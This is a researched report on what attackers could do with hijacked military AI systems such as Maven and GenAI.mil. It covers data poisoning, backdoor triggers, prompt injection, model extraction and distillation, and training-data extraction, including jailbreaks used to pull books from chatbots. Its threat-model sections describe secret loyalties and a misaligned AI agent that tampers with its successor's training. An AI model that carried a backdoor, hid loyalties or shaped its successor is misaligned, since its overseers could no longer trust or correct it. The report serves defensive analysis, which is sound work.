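# What an attacker could do with a hijacked military AI system

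## What a military AI system is and what taking control of it means

A military AI system is software that uses a trained model to do part of an armed force's work. The model is a large set of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts on many examples until the model can turn an input such as video or text into a useful output such as a label or an answer. Armed forces use these systems to review drone video, propose targets, steer weapons and answer staff questions. Hijacking a system, or taking it over, means gaining enough control to read, change or command it against its owner's wishes. This definition is deliberately broader than the everyday sense of seizing something. It covers secretly copying a targeting model as well as sending a drone to the wrong building, because both give the attacker a power that the owner meant to keep.

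Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, found that the United States has the fullest public record of plans and purchases for military AI. Britain has tried out language models for training and intelligence work, and China treats AI in military planning as a national priority.

### Three kinds of system

Recognition models label what a sensor picks up, identifying a shape as a truck or a sonar echo as a submarine. Some run on ground computers that receive a drone's video. Others run on the drone or the munition itself, where a small model can keep a weapon on its target after jamming has cut the radio link. Project Maven, a long-running American example, began about a decade ago as a Pentagon effort to have software find objects in drone footage.

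*Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access* (Vincent, 2026) reports that its descendant, the Maven Smart System, supplied by the data company Palantir, combines object detection from drone video with satellite imagery, troop records, logistics and the state of supplies. That makes it a decision-support system, meaning software that sorts information or proposes actions, such as targets, for a person to approve. It had about 50,000 users in January 2026. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026), reporting from a conference of defence officials, put the number at more than 100,000 by September, with the United States at war with Iran. At the same event, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, credited Maven with helping the military to strike 13,000 targets in 38 days. That is about 340 a day, a pace that makes it hard to check each target a second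 time.

Decision-support systems vary in how much they may do by themselves. Drinkall separates chatbots that advise a commander, systems that suggest courses of action but cannot carry them out, and agents with the authority to act. Thunderforge, a planning system from Scale AI, Anduril and Microsoft, drafts operational plans and orders and plays out the alternatives in automated war games, with a person overseeing it. In 2025 Drinkall could only infer that Maven used large language models, which take in text and produce text, but a year later the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, was telling reporters which ones Maven's users liked best (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The US Army is also fielding its own battlefield command system, Next Generation Command and Control.

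General assistants do office work. The largest is GenAI.mil, a Pentagon portal that opened in December 2025 with a version of Google's Gemini and added versions of ChatGPT and Grok on 31 August 2026. The ChatGPT version is meant for paperwork in planning, policy, logistics and administration (Lopez, *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*). In September a senior official said that 1.7 million of about 3 million personnel used the portal, about half a million of them nearly every day (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'*). Two days later another official gave a figure of more than 2 million users in one week (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*). The two counts conflict unless the officials were counting different things. By either count, more than half of the workforce has tried it.

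GenAI.mil may handle controlled unclassified information. *The military's ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon's GenAI platform* (Oliverio, 2026) describes this as sensitive government information that is not classified but still needs specific safeguards. All three models are cleared at Impact Level 5, the highest authorisation for cloud systems that store such data, according to *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026). In Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026), an OpenAI official suggested that logistics staff could use the tool to reconcile supply and maintenance updates and to draft transport requests. Even though these documents are unclassified, an enemy who read a few thousand of them together would learn a good deal about where a force is going. The Pentagon also plans to put commercial models of this class on its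 secret and top-secret networks, although officials told Nextgov that they do not want the portal's models used in combat.

### The parts an attacker could reach

Any of these systems has at least six parts an attacker might target: the training data, the weights, the software platform, the communication links, the sensors and the people who rely on the output. Shaza Arif, writing in The Forge, an Australian defence website, names sensors, links and the places where armed forces store and label data, but the weights, the platform and the people matter at least as much.

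Training data are more exposed the more people handle them. The Pentagon cannot train a model on classified data in a commercial data centre, which keeps outsiders away from the finished collection but not from the scene that the drone filmed. Fortune (2026) reported that ChatGPT Mil keeps users' data inside its own environment and that OpenAI does not train on them, so an intruder apparently could not corrupt the model's training by typing falsehoods into the chat window.

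The weights are compact, and they are valuable because whoever holds them can run the model. They often come from a supplier rather than the armed force itself. In 2026, the Pentagon began removing Anthropic's models from its classified systems after a contract dispute with the AI company over permitted uses. Months later, in September, Michael said the work was about 90% complete. A supplier's weights can therefore be deeply embedded in a military platform, and the military's security then depends partly on the supplier's. Pentagon officials also want computing power in containers close to the fighting, and any container that runs a model locally holds a copy of the weights.

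The platform is the ordinary software around the model, including accounts, databases and permissions. In a cloud system, it also includes the control plane, which administrators use to set up and change applications. Attacking the platform requires no knowledge of AI. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (Croxton, 2026) quotes an official who says Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" older data-analysis systems. The Marine Corps is opening Maven accounts at every level of command. With so much in one system, one stolen login may now give an intruder access to information that once had to be collected from several places, though separate networks for unclassified, secret and top-secret material still limit the damage.

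The owner only partly controls the system's links and sensors, because they work in contested air and water. An enemy can jam a link to block its signals. It can also spoof a sensor by sending false signals, such as fake satellite navigation, that the machine processes as real.

A person who approves each target is the last check on a corrupted output, but a weak one because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. Arif recommends keeping a human in the loop but concedes that this gives up some of the speed that justified buying the system. An armed force under pressure will be tempted to favor speed over human review.

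### Four degrees of control

In a hypothetical system, a surveillance drone sends video to a ground station, where a recognition model draws a box around each vehicle, labels it "tank", "truck" or "ambulance" and attaches a confidence score. An analyst looks at the result and may forward it as a proposed target.

An attacker with *reading* access can see the video, the labels and the scores, but changes nothing. An enemy with this access learns which of its vehicles the tool has found and, more usefully, which it has missed, so it can find out which camouflage works. If the access extends to the weights, the enemy can run the model on its own computers and practise evading it for as long as it likes.

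*Influencing inputs* means controlling some of what reaches the model. An attacker might park inflatable tanks in a field or paint a confusing pattern on a roof without breaking into anything. An attacker with deeper access could replace video frames on their way to the ground station. Either way, the attack affects only the decoys and disguised objects or the feed that the attacker has reached, and a disguise has to keep working as the viewing angle and light change.

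*Altering the model* removes that limit. An attacker who changes the weights could stop the model from drawing a box around a certain type of tank in every video from every drone that uses the model, without placing decoys in the field. The change lasts until the owner notices and restores a clean copy.

*Issuing commands* means using the tool's own functions as an authorised operator would, for example to delete detections, send the drone to the next valley, or forward a target that no analyst chose. How much an attacker can do this way depends on what the tool connects to. An attacker can do far more with a tool that passes coordinates to artillery than with one that only draws boxes around the objects it detects.

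These are not in order of severity. A stolen administrator's password can let an attacker command a system without ever touching its model, and a patient spy may prefer reading to the others because it leaves the fewest traces.

### The main attacks on models

*Data poisoning* happens before or during training. The attacker plants false or crafted examples in the data, and the model learns a wrong pattern. Arif gives the hypothetical example of a sonar classifier that confuses friendly ships with hostile ones.

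A *backdoor* is hidden behaviour that a model shows only when a chosen signal, the trigger, is present. The recognition model might label every tank correctly except those with a particular painted mark. An attacker can create a backdoor by poisoning the training data or changing the model's weights directly. Because the model behaves normally without the trigger, it can score well on an ordinary accuracy test and still have a backdoor.

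*Evasion* alters a model's input without changing the model itself, so that the model misreads the scene. Arif places this in the "testing phase", but the attack works at any time after training, including in the field. The alteration can be a change to pixels too slight for a person to notice or something as crude as a painted panel.

*Prompt injection* is an attack in which someone hides instructions in material a language model will read, such as a web page, an email or a report. The model follows them because it receives both its user's request and the material as text. In *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models*, Johansson and Riihonen (2025) asked Microsoft's Copilot about handling military data, and its answer included prompt injection among the risks.

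This attack blurs the line between influencing inputs and issuing commands. Gemini on GenAI.mil draws on retrieved documents and Google Search, according to the launch release from the War Department, the administration's name for the Defense Department, so it takes in text that outsiders wrote. An instruction planted in that text may at worst mislead the reader or extract private information if the model can only chat, but it may become an action if the model can act in other systems. It is unclear how much GenAI.mil can do so. One senior official said that staff had built 100,000 agents with it, while another told Vincent (2026) that the portal offers no way to build agents or connect it to an inbox. They probably mean different things by "agent", and that difference matters more for security than the number of agents. Outsiders may find it hard to settle the question. *Questions about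 DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) reports that experts have been urging the Pentagon's AI office, now the Super Intelligence Office, to publish the kind of information it used to supply.

In *model extraction*, an attacker queries a model many times and uses its answers to build a working copy of its abilities or, in some cases, to recover part of its weights. The attacker needs only the access an ordinary user has. Arif uses the term more loosely, for any repeated querying that draws out sensitive information.

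Security engineers sort the damage into three long-standing categories. *Confidentiality* means that only the right people can read a system's contents, and extraction breaches it. *Integrity* means that the data, model and output are what they should be. Poisoning, backdoors, evasion and prompt injection all attack integrity, and prompt injection can also breach confidentiality if the planted instruction is to reveal something. *Availability* means that the system works when its users need it. Jamming a drone's link or flooding a server until it stops responding attacks availability.

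### Hijacked, or merely wrong

AI systems also go wrong when nobody has tampered with them. Drinkall ran 90 simulated crises in which GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and LLaMA 3.1 chose military actions. All three models targeted civilian objects, with breach rates between 16.7% and 66.7%. These were older, off-the-shelf models in a simulation, so the rates don't show how the systems armed forces use now would behave. In a milder case, Johansson and Riihonen repeated a conversation with Copilot on another day and got different suggestions for no apparent reason.

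A hijacked system and a faulty one can produce the same wrong strike, but the enemy can choose the hijacked system's errors. Suppose a recognition model mislabels 1% of vehicles. Out of 1,000 vehicles, it will mislabel about ten, more or less at random, and the enemy cannot predict which ones. A hijacked model with the same accuracy can mislabel the ten vehicles the enemy picked. Most tests measure the average error rate, which is the same in both cases, so investigators need other evidence, such as access logs or a comparison of the weights with a clean copy.

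A model might also act against its owner's wishes without an outsider directing it. A former official told Nextgov that in security checks for the Pentagon's GenAI.mil, the National Security Agency looks for ways attackers might get into the environment and ways the model might get out. Only the first can lead to a hijacking. The two categories overlap, since evasion usually exploits a weakness the model already had. A government embarrassed by its own software also has a motive to blame hackers.

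### Five objectives

How an attacker gets in leaves open what the attacker wants. The same stolen login could serve a foreign intelligence service, a criminal or a disgruntled employee, and each might use it differently. The possible aims come down to five:

- Theft: taking the model, the data behind it or the secrets that pass through it.
- Degradation: making the system slower, less accurate or unavailable, so that its owner fights worse or stops trusting it.
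- Redirection: turning the system's actions to the attacker's ends, for instance by sending a weapon to a different target or supplies to the wrong place.
- Deception: using the system's output to make soldiers, commanders or the public believe something false.
- Harm to civilians: causing civilian deaths or suffering as the purpose of the attack, whether for its own sake or to discredit the force whose system did it. Civilians may also die because of a degraded or redirected system when the attacker was after something else.

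## What published threat models say attackers want

A threat model is a structured account of who might attack a system, why, by what route and with what effect. Security researchers write threat models mainly to help defenders choose what to protect, so they usually cover methods in far more detail than motives. This section compares four recent threat models with the five objectives: a taxonomy from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency; a catalogue of attack techniques from MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centres for the US government; a survey from Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons laboratory; and a think-tank report on tampering with AI models. None is specifically about military AI, and only the think-tank report ranks attackers by likelihood.

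### Aims defined by what breaks

*Adversarial Machine Learning*, the NIST taxonomy (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), sorts attacks by the property of the system that the attacker wants to violate. For predictive AI, such as a model that labels vehicles, it lists three objectives, which are breaches of availability, integrity and privacy (its term for confidentiality). It defines an integrity violation as one that makes the system's predictions suit the attacker. For generative AI, such as a chatbot, it adds *misuse enablement*, which means getting around the owner's limits on what the model will produce.

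Theft fits under privacy, and degradation fits under availability or integrity. Redirection and deception both fit under integrity, because in each case the model produces what the attacker wanted. Vassilev and colleagues describe both. Researchers have used prompt injection to make chatbots summarise sources wrongly or hide some of them, and attackers could use the same method to make an agent carry out the attacker's task instead of the user's.

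The definition of an integrity violation refers to "the adversary's objective" without specifying what that objective might be. This makes sense for an engineer, who has to repair a backdoored model in much the same way whether the attacker wanted to protect a tank or blow up a bus, but a commander would care a good deal about the difference.

The taxonomy also excludes attacks on the platforms that AI runs on, which it leaves to conventional cybersecurity. It therefore doesn't cover an intruder who uses an administrator's stolen password.

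MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) covers attacks from start to finish, and its July 2026 version lists 16 "tactics", each an attacker's immediate goal, such as scouting the target or stealing passwords. Most of these are steps toward something else. The two closest to final aims are exfiltration, which is stealing models or information about them, and impact, which covers manipulating, interrupting or destroying AI systems and eroding confidence in them. Eroding confidence deserves more attention than it gets, because if officers stop trusting a system that works, the enemy gains most of the benefit of disabling it. MITRE adds that an attacker may cause a disruption to cover up a theft, so a visible attack can mislead investigators about its aim.

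Since September 2025, each technique in the catalogue has also had a maturity grade. MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025) defines the lowest grade, Feasible, as covering techniques that have worked in a research or academic setting. The next grade is Demonstrated, and the highest is Realized, for techniques used in real incidents. In the July 2026 version, theft of AI intellectual property is Realized. Inserting a backdoor trigger into a model's input and planting false documents where a chatbot will retrieve them are both only Demonstrated.

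Smith and Ingram (2025) argue in their Sandia survey, *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape*, that attackers' aims are changing. Hackers traditionally wanted to get into a network, gain higher privileges, move around and take data. With an AI system, they can instead target the output by slowing the system down, flooding it with false positives or making it less accurate. For example, a hundred false tank detections would waste an analyst's time even if nobody fired at them. Smith and Ingram also argue that, for an attacker who already has access, ordinary hacking is often a more practical way to do this than the mathematically crafted inputs that much of the academic literature covers. The NIST taxonomy leaves out this use of ordinary hacking.

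The shift in attackers' aims that the Sandia survey describes is better read as a forecast, because there is little evidence that it has happened. In late 2022 someone uploaded a malicious package that posed as a component of PyTorch, a widely used AI toolkit. It collected usernames, network addresses and files from the computers that installed it. In early 2024 researchers found more than 100 malicious models on the sharing platform Hugging Face that could run an attacker's code on the machine of anyone who loaded them. These attackers used AI software to get into computers, which is a long-established aim. MITRE rates flooding a system with junk detections as only "Feasible".

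In the think-tank report *AI Integrity*, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) focus on secret changes to models and mostly leave theft to other researchers. The table compares all four threat models with the five objectives.

| Objective | Vassilev and colleagues | MITRE | Smith and Ingram | Banerjee and Aarne |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theft | Yes, as privacy compromise | Yes, as exfiltration | Yes | Only as a motive of states |
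| Degradation | Yes, as availability or integrity | Yes, as impact | Yes, the main concern | Yes, as sabotage |
| Redirection | Yes, within integrity | Partly, within impact | Briefly, for AI agents | Yes, as subversion |
| Deception | Yes, within integrity | Yes, as separate techniques | Only as false alarms | Yes, as biased models |
| Harm to civilians | No | Only as "societal harm" | No | No |

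### The missing aim

None of the four threat models treats harm to civilians as something an attacker might want for its own sake. MITRE comes closest, with a technique called External Harms, in which attackers use a compromised system to hurt people or organisations outside it. One variety, Societal Harm, covers harm to the general public and vulnerable groups. MITRE grades it Realized, but the example given is exposing children to vulgar content. MITRE also describes external harms as a means of furthering attackers' goals.

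*AI Integrity* also doesn't mention killing civilians. The omission is odder here because terrorists are one of the paper's four types of attacker, and most people associate terrorism with killing civilians. Banerjee and Aarne write that terrorists pursue political influence, territory and survival, either by biasing AI systems that millions of people use or by damaging American military systems.

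*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), by Miles Brundage and 25 co-authors, is mostly about criminals and states that use AI as a tool, but it also covers attacks on AI systems themselves. Its worst case is an attack on a server that directs autonomous weapons, which could lead to large-scale friendly fire or targeting of civilians. The paper presents these as possible results and doesn't specify the attacker's motive.

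*The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, starts from the harm, but it doesn't separate attacks by what the attacker wanted either. It lists six ways in which AI causes harm. Three are intentional, and one of those is attacks on AI systems. If a hijacked drone hit a hospital, the strike would go in that category whether the attacker had wanted to hit the hospital or only to make the drone miss a tank.

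This gap most likely exists because researchers wrote these frameworks for organisations that want to protect their own models, data and services, so it is not evidence that attackers lack the motive. An armed force that uses one of these frameworks as a checklist will have to add the missing item itself.

### From sabotage to secret loyalty

Banerjee and Aarne distinguish two kinds of tampering. *Model sabotage* makes a model less capable, less able to act on its own or more wasteful of computing power. *Model subversion* plants behaviour that makes the model serve the attacker, like a sleeper agent. The model's owner has a fair chance of noticing sabotage because it lowers scores on performance tests, but subversion can leave those scores unchanged.

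Banerjee and Aarne thought sabotage was unlikely for the time being because the United States and China were not yet in an urgent race to build human-level AI, and weapons development did not yet depend on it. They expected attackers to become interested once AI was central to making weapons and to the weapons themselves. AI is arguably already central to targeting. Maven's role in American strikes gives America's enemies an obvious reason to want the system to be slower or less accurate.

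*Systematic ideological bias* is one of the cruder forms of subversion. An attacker poisons the training data so that the model favors, for instance, the Chinese Communist Party. If every government employee relied on such a model, it could tilt policy papers and intelligence assessments a little at a time. The bias is always active, so evaluators can find it by repeatedly asking the model about politically sensitive topics. Removing it is harder because developers struggle to trace a bias to particular training examples, and people disagree about what a neutral answer would be.

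A *basic backdoor* stays hidden until its trigger appears. Banerjee and Aarne imagine a coding model that recognises US government software and inserts subtle flaws into it. Their military example is a drone that works normally until it detects a certain visual marker on the battlefield, then malfunctions or fails to engage the target.

The example explains backdoors well, but it doesn't fit well with the rest of their argument. Banerjee and Aarne consider only frontier models, the most capable general-purpose ones, and much of their concern is about outsiders poisoning public internet data. A drone that recognises tanks probably runs a small specialised model, trained at least partly on military footage. To poison it, an attacker would need access to that footage, the people who label it or the finished weights. The marker would also become less useful over time. Many tank crews would have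 to display it, and the other side would eventually notice which vehicles its drones kept missing and retrain the model, so the backdoor would be most useful in the first days of a war.

Of the five objectives, this drone illustrates degradation aimed at chosen targets. Banerjee and Aarne don't discuss the reverse, a marker that makes a drone attack something it should leave alone. That would be redirection, and it would be much more dangerous for anyone nearby.

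A *secret loyalty* is at the sophisticated end of the range. The model works out for itself how to advance a hidden master's interests in many different situations, without waiting for a trigger. The attacker may use the same poisoning technique as for a basic backdoor, but the model has to be more capable. A planning system that reads intelligence, compares options and drafts orders has far more scope to act on a secret loyalty than a model that can only draw boxes around trucks.

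Banerjee and Aarne call this the most severe long-term threat, but judged that the models of the time lacked the awareness, intelligence and agency to scheme on anyone's behalf. Part of that judgement is now out of date. A 2026 conference paper, *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, reports that researchers can now train proof-of-concept secret loyalties into open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, and that audits limited to questioning the model don't find them. It also mentions a deployed frontier model that systematically consulted one individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. However, the paper defines secret loyalty more loosely, to include any model whose outputs advance someone's undisclosed interests, whether or not it schemes to do so.

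Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* describes two scales, which may work better than three separate levels because the looser cases fall somewhere between a backdoor and a full schemer. The first scale covers what activates the loyalty, from a narrow trigger to the model's own continuous reading of the situation. The second covers what the model then does, from a single fixed action to whatever it judges useful. The drone that spares marked tanks is at the narrow end of both. The system's owner has some control over the second scale, because a model without permission to send orders can't send them, however loyal it is to somebody else.

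### Who would do it, and what holds them back

Banerjee and Aarne rate states as the attackers most likely to tamper with AI. States want to weaken American AI, steal intellectual property, gain an advantage on the battlefield and sabotage infrastructure. On a scale that Banerjee and Aarne take from the research organisation RAND, the most capable states can put 1,000 people and nearly $1 billion into a top-priority operation lasting several years. A leading criminal gang or a well-funded terrorist group has about ten people and $1 million on the same scale.

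*AI Integrity* cites two precedents for attacks by states: Stuxnet, malware that sabotaged a nuclear programme, and Triton, which targeted industrial control systems. They show that states will put great effort into covertly damaging technology that a rival values. Neither involved changing a trained model, so they are better evidence that states would be willing to tamper with one than that they would know how.

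On this account, states hold back mostly because they fear getting caught, which would hurt them diplomatically and might bring retaliation. They also hesitate to use a rare zero-day, a software flaw unknown to its maker, on an unimportant target. The fear of getting caught is much weaker in wartime, because a country already fighting the United States has little diplomatic goodwill left to protect. In a war, states also have easier ways to defeat a drone, such as jamming its link or hiding the tank. There is therefore a good case for ranking states above other attackers, but it doesn't establish that a state would choose tampering over its other options.

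Insiders come next, rated "moderately likely". They may be foreign recruits, ideologues or employees with a grudge, and they already know where monitoring is weak. The threat of prosecution deters them, although Banerjee and Aarne note that courts have yet to test whether American computer-crime law covers employees who subvert a model using access their job legitimately gives them. Banerjee and Aarne worry especially about executives, who can override security controls and explain away unusual access. They cite the Volkswagen emissions fraud as one precedent for unaccountable power. It is a closer parallel than they point out, because the cars' software detected official tests and reduced emissions during them, much as a backdoored model would behave better when tested.

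An executive might want to seize power, not just make money or settle a grudge. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026) deals with someone who plants secret loyalties in advanced AI systems so that the systems will help them do this. Military systems would be an obvious target for someone with that aim.

The third type is the misaligned AI agent, a model that has developed goals its developers never intended. It might tamper with the training of its successor so that the successor shares those goals. Developers increasingly use AI to build AI, which gives a misaligned model the opportunity to do this. Banerjee and Aarne thought that current models probably couldn't do it but that models might soon be able to. They give no likelihood. This attacker differs from the other three in that nobody outside the system has to break in.

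Terrorist organisations are also "moderately likely" to try, though less likely than states to succeed. With small budgets and limited skills, they are more likely to resort to crude poisoning of public data, which defenders can detect more easily. Banerjee and Aarne expect better AI hacking tools to narrow the gap by giving many moderately skilled groups abilities that once required a state.

Different routes into a model are open to different attackers. Anyone can plant poison in public data, but Banerjee and Aarne call this "spray and pray" because the attacker can't control whether the poison survives filtering or has the intended effect. Later stages of training mostly use private data, so an attacker there usually needs an insider but can be more precise. An attacker could also train a poisoned model elsewhere and swap it for the real one, though owners can catch this by checking a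 cryptographic fingerprint of the weights. A state that wanted a precise backdoor would probably recruit an employee. That would count as both a state and an insider attack, the top two categories, so the ranking of states above insiders is less clear-cut than it looks.

### Would criminals bother?

Banerjee and Aarne leave criminals off their list, arguing that tampering takes a lot of skill and pays little compared with ransomware or the theft of data or weights. They consider one scheme that might be profitable, in which someone buys a stock and then poisons the models that hedge funds use so that they recommend it. They doubt this would work well, because nobody can predict how far the models would move actual trades, regulators watch for unusual activity, and easier crimes are available.

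The fake PyTorch component fits this reasoning. Whoever uploaded it had access to AI developers' computers and used that access to collect usernames and files. MITRE does grade Financial Harm as Realized, but its definition covers theft, fraud and forgery of all kinds, so the grade doesn't show that anyone has made money by altering a model.

The claim about skill is weaker, because if one person can manage crude tampering, a gang can too. Banerjee and Aarne's own example of a real attack is the work of one security researcher, known as Pliny the Liberator. He planted text in public code repositories, which gave users a way around the safeguards of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1.

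Criminals might profit from poisoning a military model through extortion. Banerjee and Aarne observe that a developer with a poisoned model might have to restart training at ruinous cost. A gang that could prove it had poisoned the model might charge for revealing how. Criminals can also sell their access to a state, in which case the tampering needn't make money by itself. Some criminals would also want a military system to fail because the failure would help their other activities. A smuggler, for example, would gain from a naval surveillance model that failed to detect certain boats, although repainting the boats would probably be cheaper.

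Banerjee and Aarne seem to allow for some of this, since the first level of their proposed security standard is meant to stop cybercrime syndicates as well as terrorists and disgruntled employees. Threat models for military systems should include criminals too, though they are more likely to steal or work for hire than to commit sabotage for their own ends.

All of these ratings are informed guesses. "Moderately likely" doesn't specify a probability or a time period, so an armed force can't convert it into an expected number of attacks. A threat model can establish that a backdoored drone is conceivable and that a state is better placed than a terrorist group to produce one. The frequency of attacks is hard to estimate from public incident records because, as Banerjee writes elsewhere, victims are reluctant to disclose that their systems were compromised and attackers have no reason to advertise.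 MITRE's grades don't show frequency either, since a technique that attackers have used once can carry the same grade as one they use every day.

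## Experiments on stealing models and the data behind them

Of the five objectives, theft has the most public evidence. Researchers have copied parts of commercial models, extracted private text from chatbots and read weights off a working chip. In 2026, AI companies reported copying on a very large scale. Almost none of this involved a military system, and it is hard to tell how much would carry over to one, especially on a classified network where outsiders can't send queries.

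An enemy's gain depends on what it steals. A recognition model's list of labels shows what the force can recognise. If the list includes one missile launcher but not its successor, the enemy knows it can leave the successor in the open. The training images show where the force's sensors look, because each was taken from a particular angle and height, in a particular season and place. A model trained on intelligence reports may reveal whom the force watches, which endangers those people much as the biometric equipment seized by the Taliban endangered people in Afghanistan. A working copy of the model lets the enemy rehearse deception, but unlike an informant's name, it goes out of date when the force retrains the original.

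### Copying a model by questioning it

The idea behind model extraction fits in one line. The attacker sends the original model *f* a set of inputs x₁ to xₙ, records the answers, and adjusts the weights θ of a copy *g* to make this average as small as possible:

(1/n) Σ D( f(xᵢ), g_θ(xᵢ) )

Here D measures how much the two answers differ. The copy is trained in the ordinary way, except that the original's answers replace human labels. It therefore learns the original's behaviour only on the kinds of input the attacker sent. An attacker who sent 10,000 pictures of tanks in summer might get a copy that is useless in snow.

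*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) uses an older distinction between accuracy and fidelity. An accurate copy does some job about as well as the original, while a faithful copy gives the same answer as the original on every input, including those the original gets wrong. A company building a rival product needs only an accurate copy, but an enemy practicing ways to deceive the original wants a faithful one, because it is looking for the original's mistakes.

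Their own experiment aimed for fidelity and exploited the last step of a language model. The model condenses the text into a list of *h* numbers, then multiplies that list by a matrix W to get a score for each of the *l* words and word fragments in its vocabulary. In one version of Meta's LLaMA, *l* is 32,000 and *h* is 4,096, so the 32,000 scores can vary in only 4,096 independent ways. An attacker who collects the scores for enough random prompts will find that, after the first *h* lists of scores, every new list is a combination of earlier ones. The point where this starts reveals *h*, the model's width. Further linear algebra yields W, except for an unknown *h*-by-*h* transformation.

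The method found the width of five out of six open models to within one. For the sixth, GPT-2 Small, it gave 757 instead of the official 768, but the model effectively uses only 757 dimensions. Commercial services didn't show users all the scores, so Carlini and colleagues reconstructed them from the few that were shown. For less than $20, they recovered the whole final layer of two small OpenAI models, ada and babbage. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, they recovered only the width, for under $200, and estimated that the full layer would cost under $2,000.

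One layer is a small part of a model, about 131 million weights, or 2%, in the 7-billion-weight LLaMA. OpenAI had approved the attack beforehand, and both OpenAI and Google then changed their services to block it or make it more expensive. Earlier researchers had recovered much smaller and simpler networks almost exactly, but Carlini and colleagues explain that those methods fail on large language models, because these models contain components the methods can't handle and give only rounded outputs. A drone's small recognition model is probably easier to copy accurately than a chatbot, if the attacker can get precise scores out of it.

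Most of the copying that companies have reported since then aims at accuracy. *Distillation* means training a weaker model on a stronger one's answers, and developers routinely do it with their own models to make cheaper versions. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of distilling its Claude models without permission. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), they used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges: over 150,000 by DeepSeek, 3.4 million by Moonshot and 13 million by MiniMax. They mostly targeted Claude's reasoning, coding and use of software tools. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

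The campaigns were recognizable only from the pattern of requests. A prompt that asks for careful data analysis looks harmless on its own, but it becomes suspicious when hundreds of coordinated accounts send tens of thousands of variations, all aimed at the same narrow ability.

The reported numbers then grew quickly. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, published in October 2026 by the Washington think tank SCSP, cites Anthropic's claim that operators linked to Alibaba made 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June. Anthropic later put Alibaba's total for May to July at over 151 million, with a peak of nearly 3 million a day, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models*. The two periods overlap, so the figures can't be added together. SCSP also warns that these are the companies' own unverified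 counts. Chinese models have come closer to American ones on benchmarks, but the scores don't show how much of that progress came from distillation and how much from Chinese engineers' own work.

In a joint advisory on distillation campaigns (September 2026), the NSA, the FBI and the US civilian cybersecurity agency CISA officially accused six Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens (words and word fragments) since late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". They described distillation as the core of these companies' AI development.

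Some of the agencies' details can't be right. They list Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models, but R1 came out in early 2025, and neither American model was released until the second half of that year. This is a reason not to rely on the agencies' specifics, but it doesn't undo the general charge, because other companies report similar activity. According to Lawfare, Google described an attack of 100,000 queries on Gemini. Just Security reports that OpenAI told a House committee that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect its models' outputs and get around its access restrictions.

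Defences seem to be improving. In an April memo, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios argued that distilled models' abilities might not hold up as detection got better, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). By October, Anthropic had early evidence that new methods had cut the data distillers harvested from Claude by around 90 to 99 percent, according to its *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026). A 90 percent cut to a campaign of 151 million exchanges would still leave about 15 million, nearly as many as the three companies in the February case generated together.

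All of these attackers could buy access to the model they copied, or rent it from someone who had. Nobody sells access to a classified targeting model, so an enemy can distil only the commercial version of a military assistant, such as the public versions of the models on GenAI.mil. The copy would share some of the military version's behaviour and weaknesses, but would contain nothing the armed force had added.

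To copy the military version itself, an attacker would need an insider or a stolen account, and would then have to send a large number of queries. DeepSeek's campaign, the smallest of those above, used 150,000 exchanges. At one query every ten seconds, that many would keep a single account busy for 17 days without a break. This ought to stand out, because an armed force knows each user's name and job. But a recognition model that distinguishes forty kinds of vehicle would take fewer queries, because there is much less to copy.

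NSA, CISA and FBI advise companies that suspect distillation to alter their models' answers subtly, so that the copy learns from spoiled material. This defence suits a military system badly, because a mistaken suspicion could lead an armed force to mislead its own analysts, whereas a company would only annoy a customer.

An enemy can also query a military model without logging in, by putting out decoys and seeing which ones the other side attacks. Each decoy costs money and returns about one bit of information, and the result also depends on the people who approve targets, so this is a very slow way to copy the model. It may be enough to learn whether one particular disguise works.

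### Recovering the training data

A language model learns to predict the next word. For some passages, especially ones repeated many times in its training data, it does this best by memorizing the text more or less verbatim.

In 2023, *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* described a prompt that made ChatGPT stop responding like a chat assistant and sometimes output its training data verbatim. Milad Nasr and colleagues confirmed that the text was memorised by searching several terabytes of public web text for exact matches. About $200 worth of queries produced more than 10,000 distinct passages, some with real people's contact details. The prompt made ChatGPT output training data about 150 times as often as in normal use. OpenAI blocked the prompt, but the experiment showed that training the model to behave like a polite assistant had hidden the memorised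 text without removing it.

Newer models also memorise training data. In *Extracting Books from Production Language Models* (2026), Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues tried to get whole books out of four commercial models. Once they had bypassed its safeguards, Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced 95.8% of the first Harry Potter novel nearly word for word. GPT-4.1 reproduced 4% before refusing to continue. Companies had already replaced both models by then. Harry Potter is also close to a best case for the attacker, since the text appears all over the internet, whereas a classified report might appear in a training set once.

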